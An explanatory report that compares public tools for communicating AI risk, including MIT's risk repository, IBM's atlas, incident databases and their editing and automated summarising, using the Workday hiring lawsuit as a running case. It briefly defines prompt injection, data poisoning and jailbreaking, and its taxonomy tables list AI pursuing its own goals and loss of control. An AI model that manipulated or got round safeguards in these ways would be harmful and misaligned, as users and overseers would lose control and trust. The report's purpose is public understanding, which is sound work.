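# Public tools for communicating AI risk: who they serve and what they lack

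## What are these tools, whom are they for, and how can they be judged?

Public tools for communicating AI risk are the catalogues, databases, legal categories, product documents and explainers that people outside AI laboratories can use to learn what AI systems may do to them. A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into named categories. An incident database collects reported cases. A legal risk tier sets duties for a type of AI system based on how dangerous lawmakers presume it to be. Product documents come from the company that built the system. A common form is the model card, which describes what a model does, how it was tested and where it fails. Almost anyone can publish explainers, including charities, newspapers, researchers and AI companies. "The public" here means people with no professional role in AI, including those who never chose to use it but whose job, loan or benefit may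 depend on it.

### One rejected applicant, five descriptions

Derek Mobley, an American with a finance degree and experience in IT and customer service, lost his job around 2017. He then applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used hiring software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. A rejection email sent at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend convinced him that no human was reading his applications, according to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and argues that employers configure the software and make their own decisions. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), and Judge Rita Lin plans a hearing in March 2027 on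 whether a far larger group may sue together. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

Suppose it did, and it wrongly rejected Mobley. Someone who looked for his case would find five very different descriptions of it.

A risk taxonomy gives the case a label. The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a category called "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". A program assigned this category to *Incident 489*, the AI Incident Database's entry on Mobley's lawsuit. It also labelled the cause as AI and the harm as unintentional and occurring after deployment. These labels help researchers group the case with similar ones, but they don't describe how the screening works.

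In the rest of that entry, the incident database adds one sentence of description, the names of the parties preceded by the word "alleged", and a single news report from 2023. The later rulings and the 15,000 additional claimants are missing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs its own incident monitor, which has a more recent entry. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), the judge largely upheld claims that the system broke anti-discrimination law, and the entry classes the harm as "realized and ongoing". This is wrong, and a reader who trusted the summary would think Mobley had won. Lin ruled that Workday must face the claims, as ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reported, but did not rule that they are true.

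A legal tier is even more abstract. The European Union's AI Act puts software that filters job applications in its high-risk tier, which imposes duties on the firms that make it and the employers that use it. The tier is based on the software's purpose, not on how carefully it was made, so Mobley cannot learn from the tier whether this product treated him fairly. The Act also would not normally apply to an American employer hiring in America.

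Workday's own *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* is much more specific. Workday commissioned an outside firm, Secretariat, to audit a tool that grades applicants from A to D, and the document summarises the audit. Secretariat looked at six months of applications to Workday itself, for jobs in the New York area, in the five job profiles with the most applicants. It reported "no evidence of disparate impact", meaning no sign that the tool disadvantaged one group relative to another. The account of the method mentions gender and race but not age, the ground on which those 15,000 people joined the suit. Workday also warns that outcomes may differ at other employers, and gives customer trust as one reason for publishing.

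The public explainer is the easiest to follow. *Tracking Legal Trends in Age Discrimination in Employment*, from AARP, an American organisation for older people, explains in a few plain sentences that screening tools can shut out older applicants, by accident or on purpose, and cites Mobley's case. It ends its answer by advising employers to audit their tools regularly, which is sound advice but doesn't help an applicant who has just been rejected.

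### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

These four words are easy to confuse, and a simpler case helps to separate them. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, over software that allegedly rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the agency's complaint, as described by HR Dive, the software immediately rejected one applicant. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle the suit.

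Harm is damage that has already happened to people, property, rights or the environment. In this example, the harms are the applicant's lost chance of work and the breach of her right to equal treatment. A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The same age rule would be a hazard if it were installed in the software but nobody over 55 had applied yet.

The risk of a harm depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) show that the estimated likelihood depends on how the harm is defined. They reanalysed tests in which a language model ranked equally qualified résumés that carried names typical of Black and white men. For each job, they took the top 50 candidates and divided the selection rate of the less favoured group by that of the more favoured one. A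 rule of thumb in American employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory. By that rule, harm occurred in about 55% of the screening rounds. With the same model and rankings but a cut-off of 0.67, the point at which a gap among 50 candidates becomes statistically significant, it occurred in about 21%. A statement such as "there is a one in five chance of discrimination" therefore depends on a decision about what counts as discrimination, and readers need to know who made it.

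An incident is an event in which an AI system is alleged to have caused harm or, in some databases, nearly caused it. Official definitions can be stricter. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm actually occurred, and classes incidents with worse harm as "serious incidents" or "disasters". The full definition, which beSpacific reproduces, covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights (including labour rights), property, communities or the environment. Applying it means establishing that harm occurred, that the system was AI and that the system caused the harm. In Mobley's case, the harm and its cause are still disputed. In iTutorGroup's case, it is doubtful that the system was AI. The complaint described only an application form that asked for a date of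 birth and rejected people above a set age, as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out, and a programmer could write that rule in one line.

### Who reads these tools, and what for

People seek information about AI risk mainly to manage a system, make policy, choose a product, contest a decision or take part in public debate. The table matches each main audience with its usual purposes and a question it might ask.

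| Audience | Usual purpose | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Manage a system | How have similar screening tools failed, and why? |
| Auditors | Manage a system, by checking it | Which measure of bias did the maker use, and on whose data? |
| Regulators | Make policy and enforce it | Does this kind of software need rules, and does this firm obey them? |
| Journalists | Inform public debate | Is this case typical, and who can confirm it? |
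| People who use AI | Choose a product and decide when to rely on it | Is this chatbot good enough for a question about my medicine? |
| People about whom AI decides | Contest a decision | Did software reject me, who answers for it, and where can I complain? |
| Children and parents | Choose a product and set limits on it | Is this companion app suitable for a twelve-year-old? |

One person can belong in several rows, and anyone may also want to vote, protest or argue about AI as a citizen. People whom AI makes decisions about are in the weakest position. A chatbot user can see the product and stop using it, but a job applicant does not choose the employer's software and may never learn that it exists.

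A well-made tool can serve one row well and fail in another. The AI Incident Database is modelled on shared accident records in transport, which help engineers to prevent further accidents. Its organisers list the general public among its users, after system architects, product developers, public relations managers and researchers, and hope that by browsing past failures all of them "may avoid making similar mistakes". That aim makes sense for someone who builds screening software, but not for Mobley, who had made no mistake that he could avoid repeating. The organisers also ask people to submit doubtful cases, which helps an engineer looking for unfamiliar failures but would mislead a job-seeker who wanted to know how common such failures are.

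Not all of this is a defect. The public may benefit from a database that only developers open, just as air passengers benefit from crash investigations they never read. The problem arises when somebody refers the public to a specialist tool and assumes that it will inform them. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, observe that researchers wrote the existing taxonomies of language-model risks for other researchers, developers and regulators. They write that it is still unknown whether the same content can serve the people who bear the risks.

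### What people believe, and what they can do

Research on risk communication predates the current concern with AI and developed around subjects such as smoking, disease and household hazards. Two of its ideas apply directly to these tools.

One is the mental models approach, which M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out in their book *Risk Communication* (2002). People have some picture of how a hazard arises, and they interpret any new message through it. The researchers therefore begin by mapping what specialists know about the causes of the harm and the points at which someone could prevent it. Then they interview members of the public with open questions, to avoid suggesting answers, and use a wider survey to learn how common the resulting beliefs are. Comparing these beliefs with the specialists' knowledge shows which gaps and errors affect the decision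 people face. The researchers then write the message and test drafts on readers before releasing it. Their work on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, is the standard illustration. Some householders believed that radon contaminates a house permanently. Testing the house looks pointless to someone who believes that, and a leaflet with more facts about cancer will not change that conclusion.

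Job applicants may hold similar mistaken beliefs. Some probably assume that a person reads every application. According to the Reuters report in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, experts suspect that many do not know employers use AI at all, which might explain why so few have sued. Others may know about the software but think a program that never looks at age, race or disability cannot discriminate by them. Mobley's lawyers dispute this. One claim that Lin allowed to proceed is that the software relies on stand-ins such as gaps in employment history, which can count against people who have been ill. Explaining what happens to an application after it is submitted could correct both beliefs, which a list of risk categories does not do.

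The other idea is the difference between threat and efficacy information. Threat information covers how serious a danger is and whether it could affect the reader. Efficacy information covers what the reader can do about it, whether that would work, and whether the reader is able to do it. Kim Witte built the distinction into the extended parallel process model, which she published in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes backfire. People who think a threat is trivial ignore the message. People who find the threat real and see a workable response tend to act against the danger. If they see no workable response, they tend to manage their fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which fear-based messages generally worked, and worked better when accompanied by efficacy information. That evidence does not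 come from warnings about AI, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether it applies to them. Still, it is a reason to examine a page like AARP's, which describes a threat to job applicants but offers a remedy for employers to carry out. An applicant would need to know how to ask whether software screened the application, which records to keep and which agency takes complaints.

### Five tests

These ideas, together with the definitions above, yield five plain questions to put to any tool.

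1. Can non-experts find it? People search with the words of their own problem, such as "rejected in the middle of the night", and seldom with "AI incident".
2. Can they understand it? The best check is to ask readers to explain the content in their own words. Asking whether they found it clear is a much weaker one.
3. Can they judge how likely and how serious the risk is? A category name or a vivid case does not supply this, and a percentage does so only if the reader can tell what it counts.
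4. Can they act on it? The action has to be open to that reader. "Audit the system" is not open to an applicant.
5. Can they trust its sources, and for good reason? Readers should be able to see who wrote the material and who paid for it, and to trace a claim back to a document. The OECD's mistaken summary carries a label marking it as AI-generated, which is honest, but the reader still has to find the error alone.

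A tool can be usable or persuasive without leaving people better informed, and an evaluator's choice of measure can hide that failure. If people can easily navigate an interactive explainer, that shows it is usable. A frightening article about hiring software might persuade older applicants to avoid every employer that uses Workday (more than 11,500 organisations, by the company's count) without teaching them anything about their chances or their rights. To find out whether people are better informed, an evaluator has to compare their beliefs with the facts, before and after, and ideally also look at the decisions they go on to make. Even a change in the desired direction can fall short of this. Zhou and colleagues found that fuller warnings lowered people's trust in chatbots for health information without making them more confident about when to rely on one.

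## What does a reader find in a catalogue of AI risks?

The AI Risk Repository, the MIT catalogue that supplied the label on Mobley's incident record, compiles the risks named in published lists of AI risks and sorts them by cause and type of harm. Its entries are risks that researchers, companies and governments have described as possible, so they are not a record of what AI is doing to people.

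### How MIT builds the Repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers selected their documents. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and several archives of papers not yet peer reviewed. They also followed up citations and asked experts, which brought the total to 17,288 documents. Two of them then screened titles and abstracts with a program that learned from their choices and moved the most promising documents up the queue. The team stopped after 7,945, when further relevant documents seemed unlikely, read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the number included to 74.

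A document qualifies only if it is in English and proposes its own broad classification of AI risks. The team leaves out work on a single sector or kind of harm, such as a study of hiring software.

The team extracts every category and subcategory of risk from each document, keeping the original wording where it can. "Privacy risks" would be one entry, and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" would be another. According to the Repository's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each entry includes its source's title and authors, a quotation and a page number. Readers can use these to check any entry against its source.

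The researchers then code each entry's cause by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether the risk comes from a human's or an AI system's decision or action. Intent is whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment, the point at which the system goes into use. Each has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. A chatbot that invents a drug dose would be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment.

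They also code the entries by domain, meaning the kind of hazard or harm. There are seven domains and 24 subdomains, given here in slightly shortened form.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
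| Malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
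| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from many AI systems interacting |

The team started both schemes from other people's taxonomies and changed the categories until the extracted risks fitted. It has not yet tested whether outsiders would put the same risk in the same category.

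The latest version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, according to a March 2026 study by Slattery and colleagues. This agrees with the "over 1,700" in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which announced Version 4 in December 2025. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a survey from October, repeats the same two numbers. The Initiative's *About Us* page still gives a lower figure, "more than 1,600" risks from more than 65 sources. It seems to be left over from Version 3, of April 2025, which covered 65 documents.

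### What the number counts

Neither figure is a count of separate dangers. If ten documents name privacy as a risk, the database gains at least ten entries about privacy. The total also includes 87 items that the researchers decided did not meet their own definition of a risk, such as one that read only "governance - regulation". In January 2026, *Un mapa global de los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial*, a post by Alvy on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, presented the Repository as 1,700 reasons to sleep badly. Alvy was joking, and immediately added that there are solutions too, but it is natural to read a large number that way.

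An entry shows that somebody has named a risk, but not how likely the risk is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or how risks interact. The Repository includes both risks that have already hurt people and risks that nobody has yet seen, although *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) lists it among collections of risks that researchers have envisioned, apart from collections of risks that have turned into harms. Of the nine documents added in December 2025, one is a taxonomy based on 499 reported incidents and another models how AI might lead to catastrophe. Once extracted, both kinds of risk are recorded in the same kind of row.

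The number of documents that mention a risk doesn't show how serious it is. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and Slattery and colleagues regard this as a gap in the literature rather than a sign that the danger is small. About 62% of the risks concern the period after deployment and 13% the period before it. They write that judging whether this balance is right depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which was beyond the scope of their review.

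### Following one risk: fraud

Suppose a man gets a phone call from a voice exactly like his daughter's, asking for money. In the Repository, his case falls under the domain "Malicious actors", which covers deliberate misuse of AI, and the subdomain "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" (4.2 on the website, 4.3 in the published study). The subdomain covers any use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others. His case, impersonating a trusted person for money, gets half a sentence among examples that also include plagiarising research and making sexual images to humiliate someone.

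Each subdomain contains individual entries. The reader can search a preview on the website for "fraud", and each result shows a source, a quotation and a set of codes. Under the Repository's definitions, a scam that uses a cloned voice would be coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. To get the full database, the reader has to copy a spreadsheet from Google Sheets or OneDrive.

He would learn that specialists recognise the kind of fraud he met and classify it as something a person does with AI, not as a malfunction. He could also follow the reference to a paper that may go into detail. He would not learn how common such calls are, how the caller might have obtained a recording, or that he should hang up and ring his daughter on her usual number.

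His problem is also split across domains. The definition of the privacy subdomain mentions identity theft, and the one for overreliance mentions criminals who exploit people's trust in AI. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some risks span several domains, but a newcomer who has found one relevant heading has little reason to look for two more.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page, a companion to its risk catalogue, describes more than 2,200 proposed measures from 47 frameworks. The team has sorted them by who should act, at what stage and against which risk. The page has separate advice for developers and deployers, for policymakers and for researchers. Its advice for all users begins by suggesting that they use the taxonomies in their own work, which doesn't apply to someone who has received a suspicious phone call.

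### The AI Risk Navigator

In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) write that their group's datasets at MIT had always been isolated from one another and "inaccessible to a casual audience". Spencer Michaels, who built the Navigator during a fellowship, had struggled to use them himself. Each dataset had its own web address and appeared as raw tables, and nothing led from one to the next.

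The Navigator, a website that opened in April 2026, brings together the risks, reported incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, governance documents such as laws and standards, and mitigations. MIT and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have mapped over 1,000 governance documents to the risk categories and other schemes, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A visitor who clicks on the fraud subdomain sees a definition and a few main findings, followed by the relevant risks, incidents and governance documents. The search function matches meanings as well as exact words, so the man with the phone call has a better chance of finding his subject here than in the spreadsheet.

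Michaels and colleagues say the Navigator is for policymakers and regulators, researchers, risk evaluators and auditors, and industry practitioners. They do not list a casual audience. They also chose "co-location rather than synthesis", so the datasets appear side by side and readers draw the connections themselves.

This restraint makes sense for a researcher, because MIT did not collect the datasets for comparison. Each incident is listed under a single domain even when it involves several, and the governance documents come disproportionately from the United States. A confident summary could easily hide these problems. But readers who don't know about them will draw connections anyway. Someone who sees many risks and only a few incidents may decide that the danger is imaginary, when other incidents might be listed under a different domain or might never have been reported.

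The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives AI assistants advice that human visitors also need. In a guidance file, it tells the assistants to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks, to check the current count before quoting one, and to describe the Navigator as a research prototype.

### IBM's atlas for companies

IBM's public *AI risk atlas* sorts risks by where they originate in building and using a model. Input risks arise either in training, when developers feed data to the model, or at inference, when somebody sends the finished model a request. Output risks concern what the model produces, and non-technical risks include governance, legal compliance and effects on society. The October survey of taxonomies lists a further group for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. IBM also tags each risk as traditional, amplified by generative AI or new with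 it.

This order is useful to anyone repairing a system. "Data bias" belongs to training and "Decision bias" to output, so a developer would look for them in different places. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) explains that IBM made the atlas for practitioners. Companies considering AI go through the risks, plan for those that matter to them, and record why the others do not apply. A full entry contains a description, the reason for concern, a public example if there is one, and related risks in other taxonomies.

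The catalogue is written for companies, so some of the risks it lists are risks to companies. The entry "Data usage restrictions" covers laws that limit how a developer may use data, which may leave less data for training. A patient whose medical records are at stake would call the same law a protection. The entry on jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safety restrictions, lists fines and reputational damage that businesses could face. Other entries describe risks to users. "Incomplete advice", for instance, is about people who act on a model's poor medical, financial or legal advice. A non-expert can learn from that entry, but has to work out who is at risk in each one.

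The way the Atlas groups risks is a further obstacle. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme for auditors, praises the Atlas as a serious working tool but points out that IBM's categories are awkward to match with regulators' rules, which are organised by domain of harm. Members of the public also start from the harm. A rejected applicant can rarely tell whether the fault lay in the training data or in the output.

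### A periodic table of 118 risks

In May 2026, RiesgosIA.org, an educational site in Spanish and English, announced a free Periodic Table of AI Risks for students, journalists and the wider public as well as professionals. According to its press release, *New Periodic Table of AI Risks Organizes 118 Artificial Intelligence Threats*, the table groups risks by "technical nature and level of complexity". Readers begin with risks the site considers immediate and practical, such as data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and prompt injection (slipping a model instructions that change its behaviour). They then move on to broader risks such as job losses, misinformation and loss of control over AI. RiesgosIA.org presents the table as a way to build vocabulary and context, not as a risk assessment.

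Its founder, Nicolas Rodriguez, also says that the table helps people understand how risks connect. One way to check this is to compare the table with the original periodic table, where an element's position indicates its properties. Elements in the same column have similar arrangements of outer electrons and therefore tend to react in similar ways. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table and predicted the properties of elements that chemists found years later.

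Technical nature and complexity do not support that kind of inference. Two risks can be neighbours because both are technical and about equally complex, but this doesn't show whether one leads to the other or whether the same precaution works against both. The catalogue also lists 118 risks, the same as the number of elements chemists recognise. It would be an odd coincidence if AI posed exactly that many, so the periodic table format probably determined the length of the list.

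A picture explains relations when its layout stands for something. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* covers only 15 risks, all to do with security, but it follows them through the development of an AI system. For each risk, a guided tour shows which components could introduce it, where somebody could notice or encounter it, and how to mitigate it. The vocabulary is at least as hard as the periodic table's, and much of the map is meant for security staff. But the method would suit an everyday subject. A diagram could follow a job application from upload to rejection and mark where software scores it, where bias could enter, and where the applicant could ask for a human review. Such a diagram would be close to what the mental models approach recommends.

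The periodic table may still be a good way to interest readers in AI risks. A familiar layout can make a long list less daunting, and Spanish speakers have fewer such resources. The press release reports no test of what readers learn from the table.

### Are taxonomies any use as public explanation?

Taxonomies solve a vocabulary problem. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one document means that a model might leak its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. Different words can also describe similar risks. IBM's entry on hallucination, the usual term for false statements by a model, refers readers to "confabulation" in an American government framework and to "overreliance" in a list by the security organisation OWASP. A regulator and an auditor who use different lists need to know which entries match, as does a journalist who writes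 about both.

The other advantage is completeness. The documents in the Repository cover on average eight of the 24 subdomains, and some cover only one. Completeness helps the public as well as specialists, because someone whose idea of AI risk comes from one film or news story could learn from the seven domains that there are other risks. For that purpose, a single page of headings is more useful than the Repository's 1,725 rows.

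The headings are abstract, however. "Unequal performance across groups" will mean little to most people without an example, such as speech recognition that can't follow their accent. They also don't show which risks matter most. Plagiarism and weapons capable of mass harm both fall under "Malicious actors". MIT has since asked 272 experts to rate the 24 categories, but the researchers warn against adding the probabilities together, partly because the categories overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). IBM's list also overlaps, with separate entries for "Lack of training data transparency", "Lack of data transparency", "Inaccessible training data" and "Uncertain data provenance". A compliance officer may need all four, but most other readers would see them as the same worry, that nobody can say what went into the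 model.

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that taxonomies in technical language make risk look objective, when people have chosen what to name, measure and address. In their view, this favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy. The criticism is only partly fair to MIT's Repository, which has subdomains for governance failure and concentration of power. Its makers also accept that many risks come from people and AI systems together.

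The objection applies more strongly to the coding by cause. The label "AI" on Mobley's incident record leaves out the company that made the software and the employers that chose to use it. An applicant who wants to complain needs the name of a company or an agency, and neither of MIT's taxonomies has a place for one.

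## How do incident databases gather and present cases of harm?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects events that have reportedly happened, whereas MIT's Repository lists what might go wrong. Every AIID entry, including the one for Mobley's case, has fields for naming the system's developer, the organisation that used it and the people it allegedly harmed.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a shared archive modelled on accident records in transport, opened to the public in November 2020. After a plane crash, official investigators examine the wreckage and publish a finding on the cause, which every airline can then act on. The AIID has no such investigators. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states as its governing principle that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently settle whether each claim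 is true.

### How several reports become one record

The AIID counts both harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. For each candidate, editors check whether a specific event took place, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, and whether harm followed or very nearly followed. At least one source must support all this. To judge causation, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system. The system need not be the only or main cause.

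Near harm is the hardest of these ideas to apply. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a man is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice when a bank employee steps in. That counts as an incident because someone outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count, because its safeguard worked, and neither does a chatbot's false answer that nobody relied on. Editors can file a danger that has not yet led to an event as an "issue", which the AIID keeps separate from incidents.

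The AIID also separates reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's statement. An incident is the numbered record that editors write from one or more reports. For example, on 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus with six passengers in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and published a notice that listed the cause as unknown. The AIID lists the crash as Incident 1825, with that notice as a report. A later announcement of the cause, a lawsuit or an apology would belong under the same number, because it would be a later stage of the same event.

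This rule prevents one crash from being counted as five, but it works only if somebody notices later news and adds it. Nobody has done so for Mobley's record, which is still based on one article from 2023.

### Editors and views

Editors write the title of each record and a description of about 500 characters. They use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit, and keep that wording after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors can state it directly. The second version of the guide, from October 2026, adds a "cold-reader" rule that someone who has never heard of the case should be able to follow the title and description without opening a report. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to leave out taxonomy terms that don't help a general reader. Few other tools in this field have a written rule to help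 outsiders.

The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. It credits Atherton with more than 900 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so one person's interests can shape what a visitor finds. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of fake election videos in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 records added to the database between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. He preserved cases that foreign newspapers had mostly ignored, and he warns readers not to take the cluster as a measure of how often such incidents happen there.

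That batch ended at Incident 1618, and by mid-November the numbering had reached 1828. Visitors can access the records in several ways, most of which appear in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*.

| View | What a visitor gets |
|---|---|
| Discover | A search of the text and details of incidents |
| List | All incidents, with the titles of their reports |
| Table | Incidents in rows, with details such as the date and developer in columns |
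| Entities | A page for each company, product or group, with the incidents in which it appears |
| Spatial | A plot in which incidents with similar report texts lie close together |
| News digest | Recent press articles that may describe incidents |
| Roundups | An editor's review of new records by theme, now about every three months |

The latest roundup, from 6 November 2026, covers August to October. Non-experts will probably find the search and the entity pages most useful, since a person with a problem often knows the name of a company or product. Entity pages also list other organisations that appear in the same incidents, but Atherton and McGregor caution that this does not show any partnership or control. The spatial view is easy to misread because distance on it does not represent geographic distance.

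### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the source of the mistaken summary of the Workday case, uses software for most of the work that editors do at the AIID. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in September 2025:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that have to do with AI.
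2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated items.
3. The models then sort the individual articles in the same way. If most of them get a different label from the event, the event takes theirs.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles and adds details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It also checks whether the monitor already has the event.

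The process handles about 1,000 AI events a day. The OECD puts the number identified as incidents or hazards at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

The OECD monitor draws on more news than a small team of editors could read, and by October 2026 it held about 18,100 incidents and hazards. It gives a written reason for each label, so readers can see why an event is included and decide whether they agree.

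The OECD monitor's speed has drawbacks. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and OECD expects later ones to end up as separate events by mistake. This works better for a crash than for a lawsuit like Mobley's, which has already lasted three years. Software also writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, so an early misreading can remain there even after later reporting corrects it. The categories have changed in more recent entries. In an explanation from 2026, the software checks whether an article is "Complementary Information", meaning an update on an earlier incident, which may help keep old cases from reappearing as new ones.

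The two collections can also differ in what they include. In August 2026 the OECD monitor included a leak of more than nine million facial images from ClarityCheck, a people-search service that uses AI. A badly configured storage system had left the images open to anyone. The AIID's guide excludes a very similar case, in which ordinary access controls expose data from a company's AI programme, because AI did not cause the exposure. This distinction probably matters for readers who want to know which harms AI itself causes, though it may not matter to the people whose faces leaked.

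The OECD states that it does not independently verify the information, and that including an event is not an endorsement. Readers may still assume from the OECD's name that officials have checked the entries.

### Controversies as well as incidents

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope because it includes controversies, which can be public disputes over a system even where nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. According to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public resource, independent of government and industry. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

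Because AIAAIC includes algorithms and automation, it avoids arguments over whether a system counts as AI, which matter little to the people affected. The software in the iTutorGroup case may have been a one-line rule about dates of birth. An AIID editor has to decide whether that was AI, but AIAAIC can include the case simply because the rejection was automatic. AIAAIC also includes controversies, so readers have to check whether an entry describes damage or an argument about possible damage. Its format doesn't help casual visitors either. The repository is published as a spreadsheet, in a copy from 2024 with a note advising people to make their own copy if they want to filter it.

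A newer site, ai-incidents.eu, combines seven collections, including those of the AIID and the OECD. *Wenn KI versagt*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports that the site opened with 25,824 records, several of which may describe the same event. Each record links to an original source and shows whether the information comes from the supplier, someone affected or an independent investigation. It is also meant to show whether the problem is still open. These details are useful to non-experts, but full access requires registering with an email address.

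### Severity ratings by machine

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, from the group behind the AI Risk Repository, adds ratings to the AIID's records to try to help readers compare how bad incidents were, which they can't do from the records alone. The company Arcola AI runs the reports on each incident through a language model, which assigns a domain and subdomain from MIT's taxonomy, a cause and a risk tier under the EU AI Act, and rates the severity of several types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that 1,600 incidents have been classified this way. The team has spot-checked the results, but people do not review every label.

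MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study of how well such labels match human judgement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on 10 incidents, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each rating. The study compared eight language models with those agreed answers.

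For ratings with a natural order, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences much more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Before their discussion, the two humans' agreement was 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on EU risk level, which by the usual convention are "fair" and "moderate" respectively.

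A kappa score of 0.31 means that the reviewers' disagreement, weighted by size, was about 69% of what chance would produce, not that they agreed 31% of the time. They rated each incident for 10 types of harm, from injury to financial loss, and most incidents probably involved only a few. Two people will easily agree that a fake video caused no damage to property, but such agreement raises the score little because chance would also produce it. The score depends heavily on the harder cases, where there was some harm and the reviewers had to decide how much.

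With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the human score on severity. On EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The researchers then asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human scores on all five classifications.

This is promising, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers improved the instructions on the same 10 incidents they used for the final comparison. They plan to hold back separate cases in a larger study. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the human score compares two people's first opinions, while the models only had to match an answer that two people had already discussed. If two experts agree only fairly well about severity, a model that does as well as they do is still imprecise.

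The MIT AI Risk Initiative states on its *Harm Taxonomy* page that its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That matches the pilot, but it will reassure readers too much if they don't know how far the two experts differed. The page's severity scale has five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". If a chart shows an incident in the colour for the third level of financial loss, another trained person reading the same articles might well have chosen the second or fourth. The chart is a reasonable guide to the kinds of harm people report, but differences between neighbouring colours should carry little weight.

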